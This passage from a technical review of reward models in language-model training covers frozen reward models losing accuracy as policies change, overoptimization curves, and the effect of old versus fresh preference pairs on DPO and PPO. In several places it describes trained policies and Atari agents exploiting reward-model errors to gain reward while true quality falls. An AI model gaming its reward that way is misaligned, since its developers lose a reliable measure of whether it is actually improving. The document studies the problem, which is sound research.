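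In one experiment, researchers fitted a reward model to 50,000 comparisons of early outputs and froze it. They then trained a policy on pairs of its own responses, using the frozen model to choose the better one. As training went on, they sampled new pairs from the current policy and checked how often the reward model agreed with the program that judged which response was better. The reward model's accuracy fell in most tasks, most clearly in the word and arithmetic tasks, and at some points it was close to 50%, the level expected from chance. The prompts, the standard and the labels had not changed, so the change in the policy was enough to cause the drop.

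The pairs may have become harder as the policy improved, but that can't explain the whole loss. In another run, the researchers periodically labelled some of the policy's latest pairs with the program and trained the reward model on them. This updated model stayed well above chance and in some cases became more accurate, while the original frozen model did worse on the same responses. The updated model was trained on between 2,600 and 5,600 comparisons in total, depending on the task, which fits the theoretical point that more comparisons of the old kind don't fix a mismatch.

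Written rules like these are easy to exploit, and the policies in the word task had only 125 million parameters. Updating also helped in a more realistic chat setting with a 7-billion-parameter policy, where a strong reward model supplied the true preferences. The advantage there was smaller and appeared mainly early in training.

### Prompts and responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) asked whether new prompts or new responses reduce a reward model's accuracy more. They tested a reward model trained on English summaries after machine-translating the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They kept the original labels, assuming that translation does not change which summary is better.

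| What the researchers translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and translating the prompts lowered it by 2. The calibration error in the last column is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. If the model is 80% sure of its choices on a group of pairs, it should be right on 80% of them. The model was also more overconfident on translated responses.

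The researchers then damaged the texts by inserting, deleting and replacing random words. With light damage to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy damage, confidence also fell sharply, and the calibration error became smaller than on clean text. This suggests that a reward model is most misleading on slightly unfamiliar responses, such as those from the next version of the same chat model.

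LeVine and colleagues tried to detect such responses automatically, using a signal computed from the two scores that the reward model gives to a pair. Given one pair with translated responses and one in English, the signal identified the translated pair 73% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. That is too weak to rely on, especially for a change as obvious as a different language.

Translated text is only a rough substitute for a newer model's writing. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) used responses from different language models. They trained each reward model on one of three public datasets and tested it on that dataset and five others. Across nine combinations of base model and training data, accuracy averaged 77% on held-out comparisons from the training dataset and 66% on the other datasets.

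This 10-point loss combines the effects of different prompts, responses and annotators. Some datasets are also harder than others, and the results for the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, show how much this matters.

| Trained on | Tested on Chatbot Arena | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 74.1% | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 67.4% | 70.4% | 63.9% |
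| UltraFeedback | 74.4% | 58.0% | 77.7% |

On the Chatbot Arena comparisons, the model trained on UltraFeedback did as well as the one trained on Chatbot Arena, even though UltraFeedback contains different responses and was labelled by GPT-4 rather than people. On HH-RLHF, it scored 12 points lower than the model trained on that dataset. Data from one source can evidently transfer to another completely or hardly at all, and an average over datasets hides this.

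The main subject of the paper is the difference between explicit reward models, the separate networks used in RLHF, and implicit ones, the scores that a DPO-trained policy implies. The two were about equally accurate on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the implicit model was on average 3 points worse, and at most 7. (These figures describe the gap between the two kinds, though readers can easily mistake them for the whole loss from distribution shift.)

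In a more controlled test, Lin and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback prompts and the GPT-4 labelling procedure but replaced the responses with ones from Llama 3 8B, before and after further preference training. The implicit reward model was again less accurate than the explicit one. When the researchers used each kind to label a policy's new responses over two rounds of training, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. A developer who runs DPO on old comparisons and then uses the resulting model to judge new text should therefore expect that model to become outdated sooner than a separate reward model would.

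In their 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, updated in 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that many reward models still generalize poorly, especially those that output only a score. Models that write a critique before giving a verdict usually do better. In one comparison they cite, a model of each kind picked the best of 32 answers to mathematics problems outside its training distribution. The critique-writing model's picks were right 44.6% of the time, and the score-only model's about 39%.

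### A frozen judge that stayed accurate

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026), by contrast, Agnihotri and Kapoor froze a judge before training a policy against it, and the judge remained accurate on the policy's answers as they changed.

The researchers' judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters. It takes a mathematics problem and an answer, but not the reference answer, and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. To calibrate these probabilities, they fitted a scale and an offset to 1,024 labelled answers from four 2024 models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They then used the judge's probability as the reward to train a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps.

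The policy wrote 25,600 answers during training, and the researchers checked all of them against the answer key. The judge's calibration error was 7.4 points. Given a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, it scored the correct one higher 95.6% of the time. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so the policy had not learned to inflate its rewards. On a separate set of 500 problems, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward and 72.8% when rewards were random.

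So a reward source does not necessarily deteriorate as soon as the policy changes. But this policy did not change very much. It trained for 100 steps, its accuracy rose by less than 5 points, and the clearest change in its writing was that answers became about a quarter longer. The experiment also covered only one small policy, one subject and one random seed.

### Do checkable answers explain it?

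Unlike a reply in Meta's chats, a mathematics answer is right or wrong regardless of its source. A reward model trained on chat has to learn which features of certain replies people liked, and those features may stop predicting people's preferences when the replies change. A model that judges mathematics could in principle ignore such features and check the working.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. Their questions also had checkable answers, and included 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. They divided nine language models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of these problems, and a mostly newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

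Across three base models and three training methods, every judge trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Part of the drop may be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. But judges retrained on the stronger models' answers did better on them, so the older training data also contributed. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did about as well on the weaker models' answers as judges trained on those, and sometimes better, perhaps because a judge that can find subtle mistakes can also find obvious ones.

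The frozen reward model in *D2PO* also lost accuracy on an arithmetic task, falling to near chance even though every expression had exactly one correct solution. Having checkable answers is therefore not enough to keep a reward model accurate.

It seems to matter more whether the judge can check the answers itself. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a judge that was about 15 times the size of the policy and could probably solve most of the problems. They also tested a simpler judge, built on the same underlying model, that used its ordinary next-word probabilities. Its calibration was worse, with an error of 14.1 points, but it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 94.3% of the time. The researchers calibrated both judges the same way on the same labelled answers, so they credit the first judge's more realistic probabilities to its training for making decisions. Both judges ranked answers accurately,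 which is probably due more to the underlying model's knowledge of mathematics.

The judge did worse where that knowledge was insufficient. On 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. It showed a similar weakness on code in a test on fixed answers. Programs are as checkable as mathematics when they can be run, but the judge could only read them. Of the programs it gave more than a 90% chance of being correct before calibration, 74% were correct.

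Old reward models are usually used in less favorable conditions than those in this experiment. The reward model stays fixed while the policies become more capable, and eventually they write answers that it can't verify. Singh and colleagues come closer to those conditions, using judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters to assess answers from models of up to 70 billion.

The successful judge also depended very little on old labels. Its developers had trained it for general decision-making, not on reward-model data, and used the 1,024 labelled answers only to set two numbers. It shows that not every frozen judge soon goes out of date, but it doesn't show that old human comparisons stay informative. With comparisons like Meta's, a more capable judge could not determine the answer from the conversation alone, because which reply is more engaging depends on the people reading it.

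## What happens to a later model trained against an old reward model?

A model trained against an old reward model can keep earning more reward while getting worse at its task. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) saw this in three of nine video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

The researchers first trained a reward model for each game alongside a player, a program that learned the game. A judge compared clips of the player's games, each about 1.7 seconds long, and the reward model learned from 6,800 of these comparisons, most of them made while the player was improving. In most of the experiments, the judge was a program with access to the game score. The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new player against it from scratch.

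Training new agents against frozen reward models gave no significant advantage in any game, although a finished reward model ought to be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the original ones. The new agents' predicted reward rose steeply as their game score fell, because they had found behavior that the reward model scored too highly.

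Each frozen reward model had already helped to train one good player, so it wasn't simply a bad model. While learning, the new player probably encountered situations that appeared in none of the old clips. When judging continued during training, such exploits soon appeared in the clips, and the judge could mark them down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback.

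### Why training finds the errors

Training makes overrated responses more common because they score well, as the example of the invented source showed. This happens even if the reward model's errors are random.

Suppose the quality of a policy's responses has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. On random pairs, this reward model picks the better response 75% of the time, and its errors average zero. But if we sample 100 responses and keep the one with the highest score, that score is on average 3.55 points above the mean, and only half of that, 1.77 points, is real quality, while the rest is error.

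*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if quality and error are both normally distributed, the real share of any gain in score is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. That share is the same at every score, so such errors make the reward model overstate gains but never make quality fall. Quality falls only if the errors grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, as they did for the linear reward model that kept rewarding longer answers. Gao and colleagues think errors of this second kind caused most of the falls they measured. They had also seen trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

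### The overoptimization curve

Measuring such a fall takes far more judgments than people can affordably supply. Gao and colleagues therefore used a gold reward model, a large model that stands in for human judges, with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of a policy's responses. The researchers fitted smaller reward models to these labels, trained policies against the smaller models by reinforcement learning, and used the gold model to measure the results. The gold reward followed the curve

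$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}}\big]}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the policy before training and $R=0$ is its average gold reward. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty). Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much the policy gains at first and $\beta$ how quickly the gains run out.

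The slope of the reward curve is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, which is zero when $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the reward peaks at $\log d=1$, where $d=2.72$ and the KL divergence is $d^2=7.4$ nats. It returns to zero at $\log d=\alpha/\beta=2$, where $d=7.39$ and the divergence is 54.6 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
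| 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.12 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10.00 | −1.51 |

Training beyond the peak is called overoptimization. It can't be detected from the reward model's score, which keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$. Meta's V12 may have been an example, since it had the highest win rate on user traffic but engagement fell.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$. In the example, lowering $\beta$ only from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the best reward from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons had no effect on it.

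Gao and colleagues also trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against reward models of the same size. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Two policy sizes are little evidence for a general rule, but if the pattern holds, a stronger successor gains less from a given reward model and can diverge no further before overoptimization begins.

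In these experiments, the comparisons were between outputs from the kind of policy that training started from, so at $d=0$ the reward model was scoring outputs similar to those it had learned from. An old reward model may be scoring unfamiliar outputs as soon as a new model's training begins. The curve would then probably predict better results than the new model achieves, though Gao and colleagues did not test this.

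### Later work on the curve

Later research confirmed that reward rises and then falls, but left the exact formula less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, so developers don't avoid the problem by skipping the reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments of the trained models' responses in place of gold reward. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well.

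Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$ nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

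$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt.

Both limits follow from the fact that the best of $n$ independent draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average. A policy that always gives the best of $n$ responses has moved about $\log n$ nats, so a budget of $K$ nats allows a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are candidates for the current prompt, and no method can do better than picking the best of those.

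The divergence that the data can support grows with the logarithm of $M$. Ten times as many comparisons justify moving only $\log 10=2.3$ nats further. In this model, unjudged responses are a complete unknown, whereas real reward models generalize to them to some extent. But the predicted shape also appeared in experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, a formula that accounted for at least 95% of the variation in nearly every setting. (For the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted equally well.)

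Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted responses sampled from a fixed model instead of training a policy. The same model had written the compared responses. Even under these favorable conditions, the benefit of adding comparisons shrank quickly. Adding comparisons of an older model's responses would probably help even less.

### What the KL penalty buys and costs

The curve suggests stopping training near the peak. The KL penalty has much the same effect. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the penalty made the policy settle sooner but did not change the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

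The penalty therefore makes training safer but limits improvement. By the formula above, a policy held to 2 nats can gain at most 2 standard deviations of true reward, and one held to 8 nats can gain at most 4. These limits apply even with a perfect reward model. A developer who expects the old labels to be reliable only near the starting model can choose a strong penalty, but this stage of training will then not improve the model much.

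Developers also can't determine the right penalty strength directly, because in practice they have no gold reward model and need new human judgments to find the peak. When the comparisons come from an earlier model, the penalty does not reduce the distance between the new policy's starting point and the old responses.

### Reward models that don't match the policy

That initial distance can matter even between closely related models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good response out of four, and tested whether the benchmark's scores predict how well reward models work in training. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a policy that started as Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1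 on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills.

Some of the reward models started from Tulu models and others from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base model. The comparisons came from the Tulu collection, the Skywork collection, or both. The prompts for PPO came from the Tulu collection.

| Comparisons | Reward model built on | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
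|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu and Skywork | Tulu | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
| Tulu and Skywork | Llama Instruct | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu | Llama Instruct | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Skywork | Tulu | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were also the best at choosing among 16 responses from the untrained policy (fourth column, which uses different tests from the last column). But when used to train the policy, they raised its average score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the reward models that matched the policy in both respects. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap.

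Malik and colleagues attribute the last row to a mismatch between the prompts used for the reward model and those used for PPO. But the responses also differed, and the Tulu collection included some from the policy itself. The benchmark did identify very bad reward models. Three that the researchers deliberately trained on reversed labels scored 42 or less, and their policies ended between 38.0 and 56.4. Among decent reward models, the match with the policy mattered more than the benchmark score.

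The cause is unclear, but part of it may be that reward models slightly favored responses from their own base model's family. The evidence is also limited to one policy and three reward models built on Llama Instruct.

The same comparisons gave good results when the reward model was built on the policy's own family and poor results when it was built on a more distantly related model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of reusing the finished model. A developer with a new language model would keep the old labels and train a new reward model on them, starting from the new language model. Because the Tulu data contained some of the policy's own responses, the experiment doesn't show how well this works when all the responses are old.

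### Good test scores, poor results

Malik and colleagues judged the trained policies with automatic tests, while Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They took nine popular reward models with high scores on the first version of RewardBench and had each one label responses that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had written to 8,000 prompts. They trained a copy of Llama on each set of labels with DPO and entered the nine resulting models in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous responses.

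After 12,190 votes, the best of the nine was 38 points above the original Llama, which on the Arena's scale means users would prefer its response about 55% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, within the margin of error. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse models. This may be partly because all nine had been chosen from near the top, where differences in score mean little.

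Frick and colleagues also built a test, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which includes 16,038 human votes on responses from 20 leading models of the time. A reward model's accuracy on these votes was the best single predictor of how well models trained against it would do, with a correlation of 0.77. Giving more weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst raised the correlation to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness on any kind of prompt, and that an average across all kinds would not show that weakness. They add that they can collect new votes whenever models or preferences change.

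Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, varied the source of the training pairs. They trained five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The pairs came from the policy itself for a given share of the prompts, and from other models for the rest. A larger reward model labeled all the pairs.

| Pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses | Reward variance |
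|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

A developer who tested these five reward models on other models' responses would choose the last, even though it is the least accurate on the responses it would have to score. When a policy was trained against a reward model like this, accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own, true reward tended to fall.

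The last column shows a second reason why training against such a reward model works poorly. Reward variance measures how much the scores differ among a policy's responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above average and lowers that of the others. If two responses score 0.70 and 0.71, the policy barely changes, even if the better response has the higher score. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer.

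They tested this with an artificial reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave all responses similar scores. Over the same amount of training, it improved the policy less than some reward models that made many mistakes. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The artificial model contributes to the negative correlation because it was perfectly accurate but improved the policy slowly. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because inaccurate reward models stop improving the policy sooner and can start to make it worse.

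Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose an old reward model learned mainly to tell working programs from broken ones. If nearly all of a new policy's programs work, they may all get similar scores, in which case the old labels provide little training signal. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that one reward model can be much better than another for training one starting policy, yet much worse for training a different one.

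One experiment seems to contradict the case for testing reward models on the policy's own responses. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the labels in one dataset, then used each in turn as the true reward for the others. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated at 0.64 with the outcome of PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. Replacing the benchmark's responses with the policy's own improved the prediction slightly for PPO but worsened it for choosing the best of several responses.

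But these ten reward models differed only in label noise, which affects familiar and unfamiliar responses alike. They did not differ in the age of the model whose responses they learned from, so the test could not detect the kind of aging that Razin and colleagues measured. Wen and colleagues did find that the quality of the test responses mattered. For PPO, the most informative pairs had a better response that was among the best available, presumably because PPO moves the policy toward such responses.

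### How many fresh labels would reveal the loss?

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from its own training data. These have the same age and source as the training comparisons, so they become outdated at the same time. A reward model that scored 72.5% on held-out pairs two years ago will score the same on them today, whatever the current policy writes. To detect a loss of accuracy on the current policy's responses, developers need people to judge pairs of those responses.

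It doesn't require many of them if the loss is large. Let $p_0$ be the old accuracy and $p_1$ the accuracy on the new pairs. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the change, the number of labels is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

The factor 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. For a fall from 72.5% to 57.5%, about what Meta's September reward model suffered within a month,

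$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.447+0.84\times0.494}{0.15}\right)^2\approx 74$$

so about 75 labels are enough. For a fall to 67.5%, the numerator is almost the same, but the denominator is 0.05 and the answer is about 640. A loss one third as large takes nearly nine times as many labels.

The calculation assumes that the old accuracy is known exactly and that the new labels are independent, so the pairs should come from different prompts. A fall in accuracy might also mean that the new pairs are harder, since two good responses are difficult to rank. A second annotator can help distinguish these explanations. If annotators agree with each other as often as they did on the old pairs, but the reward model's rankings match theirs less often, the reward model is probably the cause.

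The timing of the test matters as much as its size. In the earlier example, one answer in a thousand cited an invented source, and the reward model overrated those answers. A test of 75 pairs (150 answers) before training would have only a 14% chance of including at least one of them. If training raises the rate to one in twenty, a test of the same size after training will almost certainly include several.

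## Do old comparison pairs train a model as well as fresh ones?

In controlled experiments, strong models tend to improve more on pairs of their own recent responses than on pairs that other models wrote earlier. Weak models often do better with the earlier pairs, and a mixture sometimes works best. Most of these experiments used DPO or a similar loss, which trains the policy on the pairs directly, and nearly all used a model to decide which response was better.

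### Pairs that the policy would never write

DPO's loss depends only on how much training has widened the log-probability gap between the two recorded answers, not on the answers the model would actually give. Suppose a new model's own answers to a prompt typically have a log-probability of about −100 nats, while the two answers in an old pair have −200 and −210. As in the JavaScript example, training could raise the preferred answer by 4 nats and lower the other by 4, which brings the loss down to 0.37. The preferred answer is then 55 times as likely as before, but still about $e^{96}$ times less likely than one of the model's typical answers. Training could also reach the same loss by lowering the preferred answer by 20 nats and the other by 28.

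Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the policy that minimises this loss. If the preferred and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, it is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

With $\beta=0.1$, if a response is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones, its reference probability is multiplied by $2^{10}=1{,}024$ before normalisation. If a response appears in neither group, the ratio of its frequencies in the two groups is zero over zero, so the data do not determine its probability.

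Pan and colleagues also give a theorem in which a training step leaves the probability of an unjudged response unchanged. This is an idealisation, because the features of a real network link unjudged responses to judged ones. If the model would write neither response in an old pair, training on that pair can change what it writes only through these links.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, explain that losses based on the difference between two responses often lower the probability of both, which causes the drift toward unjudged responses described earlier. They also point out that the loss lowers the probability of one response even when both may be better than anything the model now writes.

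### Online and offline training from the same labels

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using the same labelled pairs. A preference model with 11 billion parameters, used in place of people, labelled four public datasets of summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. In offline training, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from these pairs. In online training, a second preference model, the same size as the policy, learned from the pairs and then labelled new pairs that the policy generated as it trained. Both methods used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between two responses instead of an ever wider one.

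The online policies generally beat a fixed opponent more often than the offline ones did at the same KL divergence from the starting model, with the large preference model as judge. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets, most clearly for summaries and helpfulness.

The online policies had no extra information about preferences, and their labels were less accurate. The small preference model's labels matched the large one's on roughly 70% to 90% of its training pairs, and its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from those pairs. The old pairs were also not especially unfamiliar to the policy, because the researchers had first fine-tuned the starting model on all the responses in the datasets.

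Coverage could explain the gap, because an online policy changes as it trains and so produces more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. Except on Chatbot Arena, this did little better than training on the original pairs. Training on the same pairs in their original order, however, reproduced the online result. A little shuffling did no harm, but more shuffling made the results worse. A pair therefore seems most useful at about the point in training when the policy would write those responses itself. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: each update on fresh pairs improves the coverage of the samples used for the next one.

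The researchers also tested whether old responses are a poor guide simply because they are bad, and found that closeness to the starting model mattered more than quality. They took both responses in each pair from the finished online policy, which was far better than the starting model, and had the large preference model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the policy. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from a partly trained policy worked better than pairs from two later points in training.

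Offline policies were better at the ranking task that the loss trains, ordering 60% to 70% of the recorded pairs correctly compared with about half for online policies, but they wrote worse responses. The recorded preferred responses became less likely in every run, and the drop was largest in offline training. Offline policies had apparently learned to rank old responses by making both responses in a pair unlikely, and the rejected one even less likely than the preferred one.

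Tang and colleagues then replaced IPO with plain imitation of the preferred responses. Online training still did better than the original offline pairs on most datasets, but the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as the online run. Timing may therefore matter mainly for losses that compare two responses. As policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and the original offline pairs narrowed slowly.

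### How fresh do the pairs have to be?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied only the age of the responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on its own responses, and the same reward model chose the best and worst response to each prompt in every run. In the offline run, all responses came from the model before training. In the other runs, the researchers updated the model generating the responses to the latest version every 1, 5 or 10 steps.

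They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares a policy's answers to 805 prompts with those of another GPT-4 model. Win rates here and below include the benchmark's correction for the judge's preference for long answers. The win rate was 27.3% for the starting model, 53.2% for the offline policy, 81.6% for the policy with responses refreshed every 10 steps, and 83.1% for the fully online policy.

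On math problems whose answers were checked by a program, training on responses up to 100 steps old worked about as well as fully online training. Accuracy on a set of 500 problems rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline training, 58.9% with responses refreshed every 100 steps, and 58.7% with fully online training.

Part of the gain on AlpacaEval may come from a larger number of distinct pairs. The researchers trained on 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, so the refreshed runs saw new pairs each time a prompt came up again, while the offline run probably repeated old ones.

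In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) found almost no difference between on-policy and off-policy pairs for the same Llama model, which seems to contradict this result. But their on-policy responses all came from the model before training, which Lanchantin and colleagues would call offline. Their off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset of several other models' answers. The same reward model labelled both sets. Training raised the win rate from 24.4% to 27.3% with the model's own responses and to 27.9% with the other models' responses. Together, the two studies suggest that refreshing the responses during training can matter more than whether the first batch came from the model itself.

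A more recent experiment found no benefit from refreshing the data. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained multilingual models of 3 and 9 billion parameters on a single batch of their own responses, ranked by a reward model. Training on another model's responses helped less, but online training did no better than the single batch. According to the main judge, the larger model beat its starting version in only 54% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the language, so it may not have changed enough for its original responses to become outdated.

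Pairs from elsewhere can also match fresh ones under certain conditions. In *Humanline* (2025), Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh found that online training of Llama 3 8B Instruct gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of ordinary offline training. The gap disappeared when they changed offline training by regularly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and stopping tokens from affecting the update once their probability had changed too much. They expect this to work only if the recorded responses already have a high average probability per token under the starting model. A developer can measure this probability for old pairs without collecting new labels.

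### Does training have two stages?

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds each, with every possible order of UltraFeedback pairs ("old" in the table) and pairs of the model's own responses ("own"). They sampled new responses from the model before each round. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled all the pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

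| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Old | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Old | Old | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Old | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | Old | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama, which had already been through preference training, always gained more from its own responses than from the old pairs. Phi-2, the weakest model, always did better with the old pairs, and its first round of training on its own responses made it worse. Zephyr did best when trained on the old pairs first and its own responses second.

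Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A model in the early stage benefits from diverse responses, which teach it what people prefer, while a model in the later stage benefits from high-quality responses close to the best it can write. By their account, Llama was in the later stage throughout, Phi-2 never left the early stage, and Zephyr moved from the early stage to the later one after training on old pairs.

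Assigning stages after seeing the table only restates the results, so the explanation needs a way to identify the stage in advance. The researchers propose using the preference model to compare the policy's responses with the dataset's responses to the same prompts. If the policy's responses win more than half the time, the policy is in the later stage and should train on its own responses. The test used 2,000 prompts and about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training.

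The test's recommendation was right for eight of the nine starting points in the table and for all six in a later experiment with Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B. But 14 out of 15 overstates the evidence, because for four of the five models the recommendation was the same at every starting point. Those cases show that the test can distinguish models that are strong relative to the dataset from weak ones, but not that a model passes through stages.

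Zephyr was the only model that changed stage, and the test's one error was also on Zephyr. After a first round of training on its own responses, Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons, so the test recommended using its own responses again. But training on the old pairs raised its win rate by 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for its own responses. The researchers' explanation is that Zephyr's responses were slightly worse, since they won only 46% of comparisons when a GPT-4 model was the judge. That is plausible because PairRM is a small model, but the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the result. The test also failed once with another loss, SLiC-HF, when it recommended Llama's own responses after a round on old pairs and the win rate then fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

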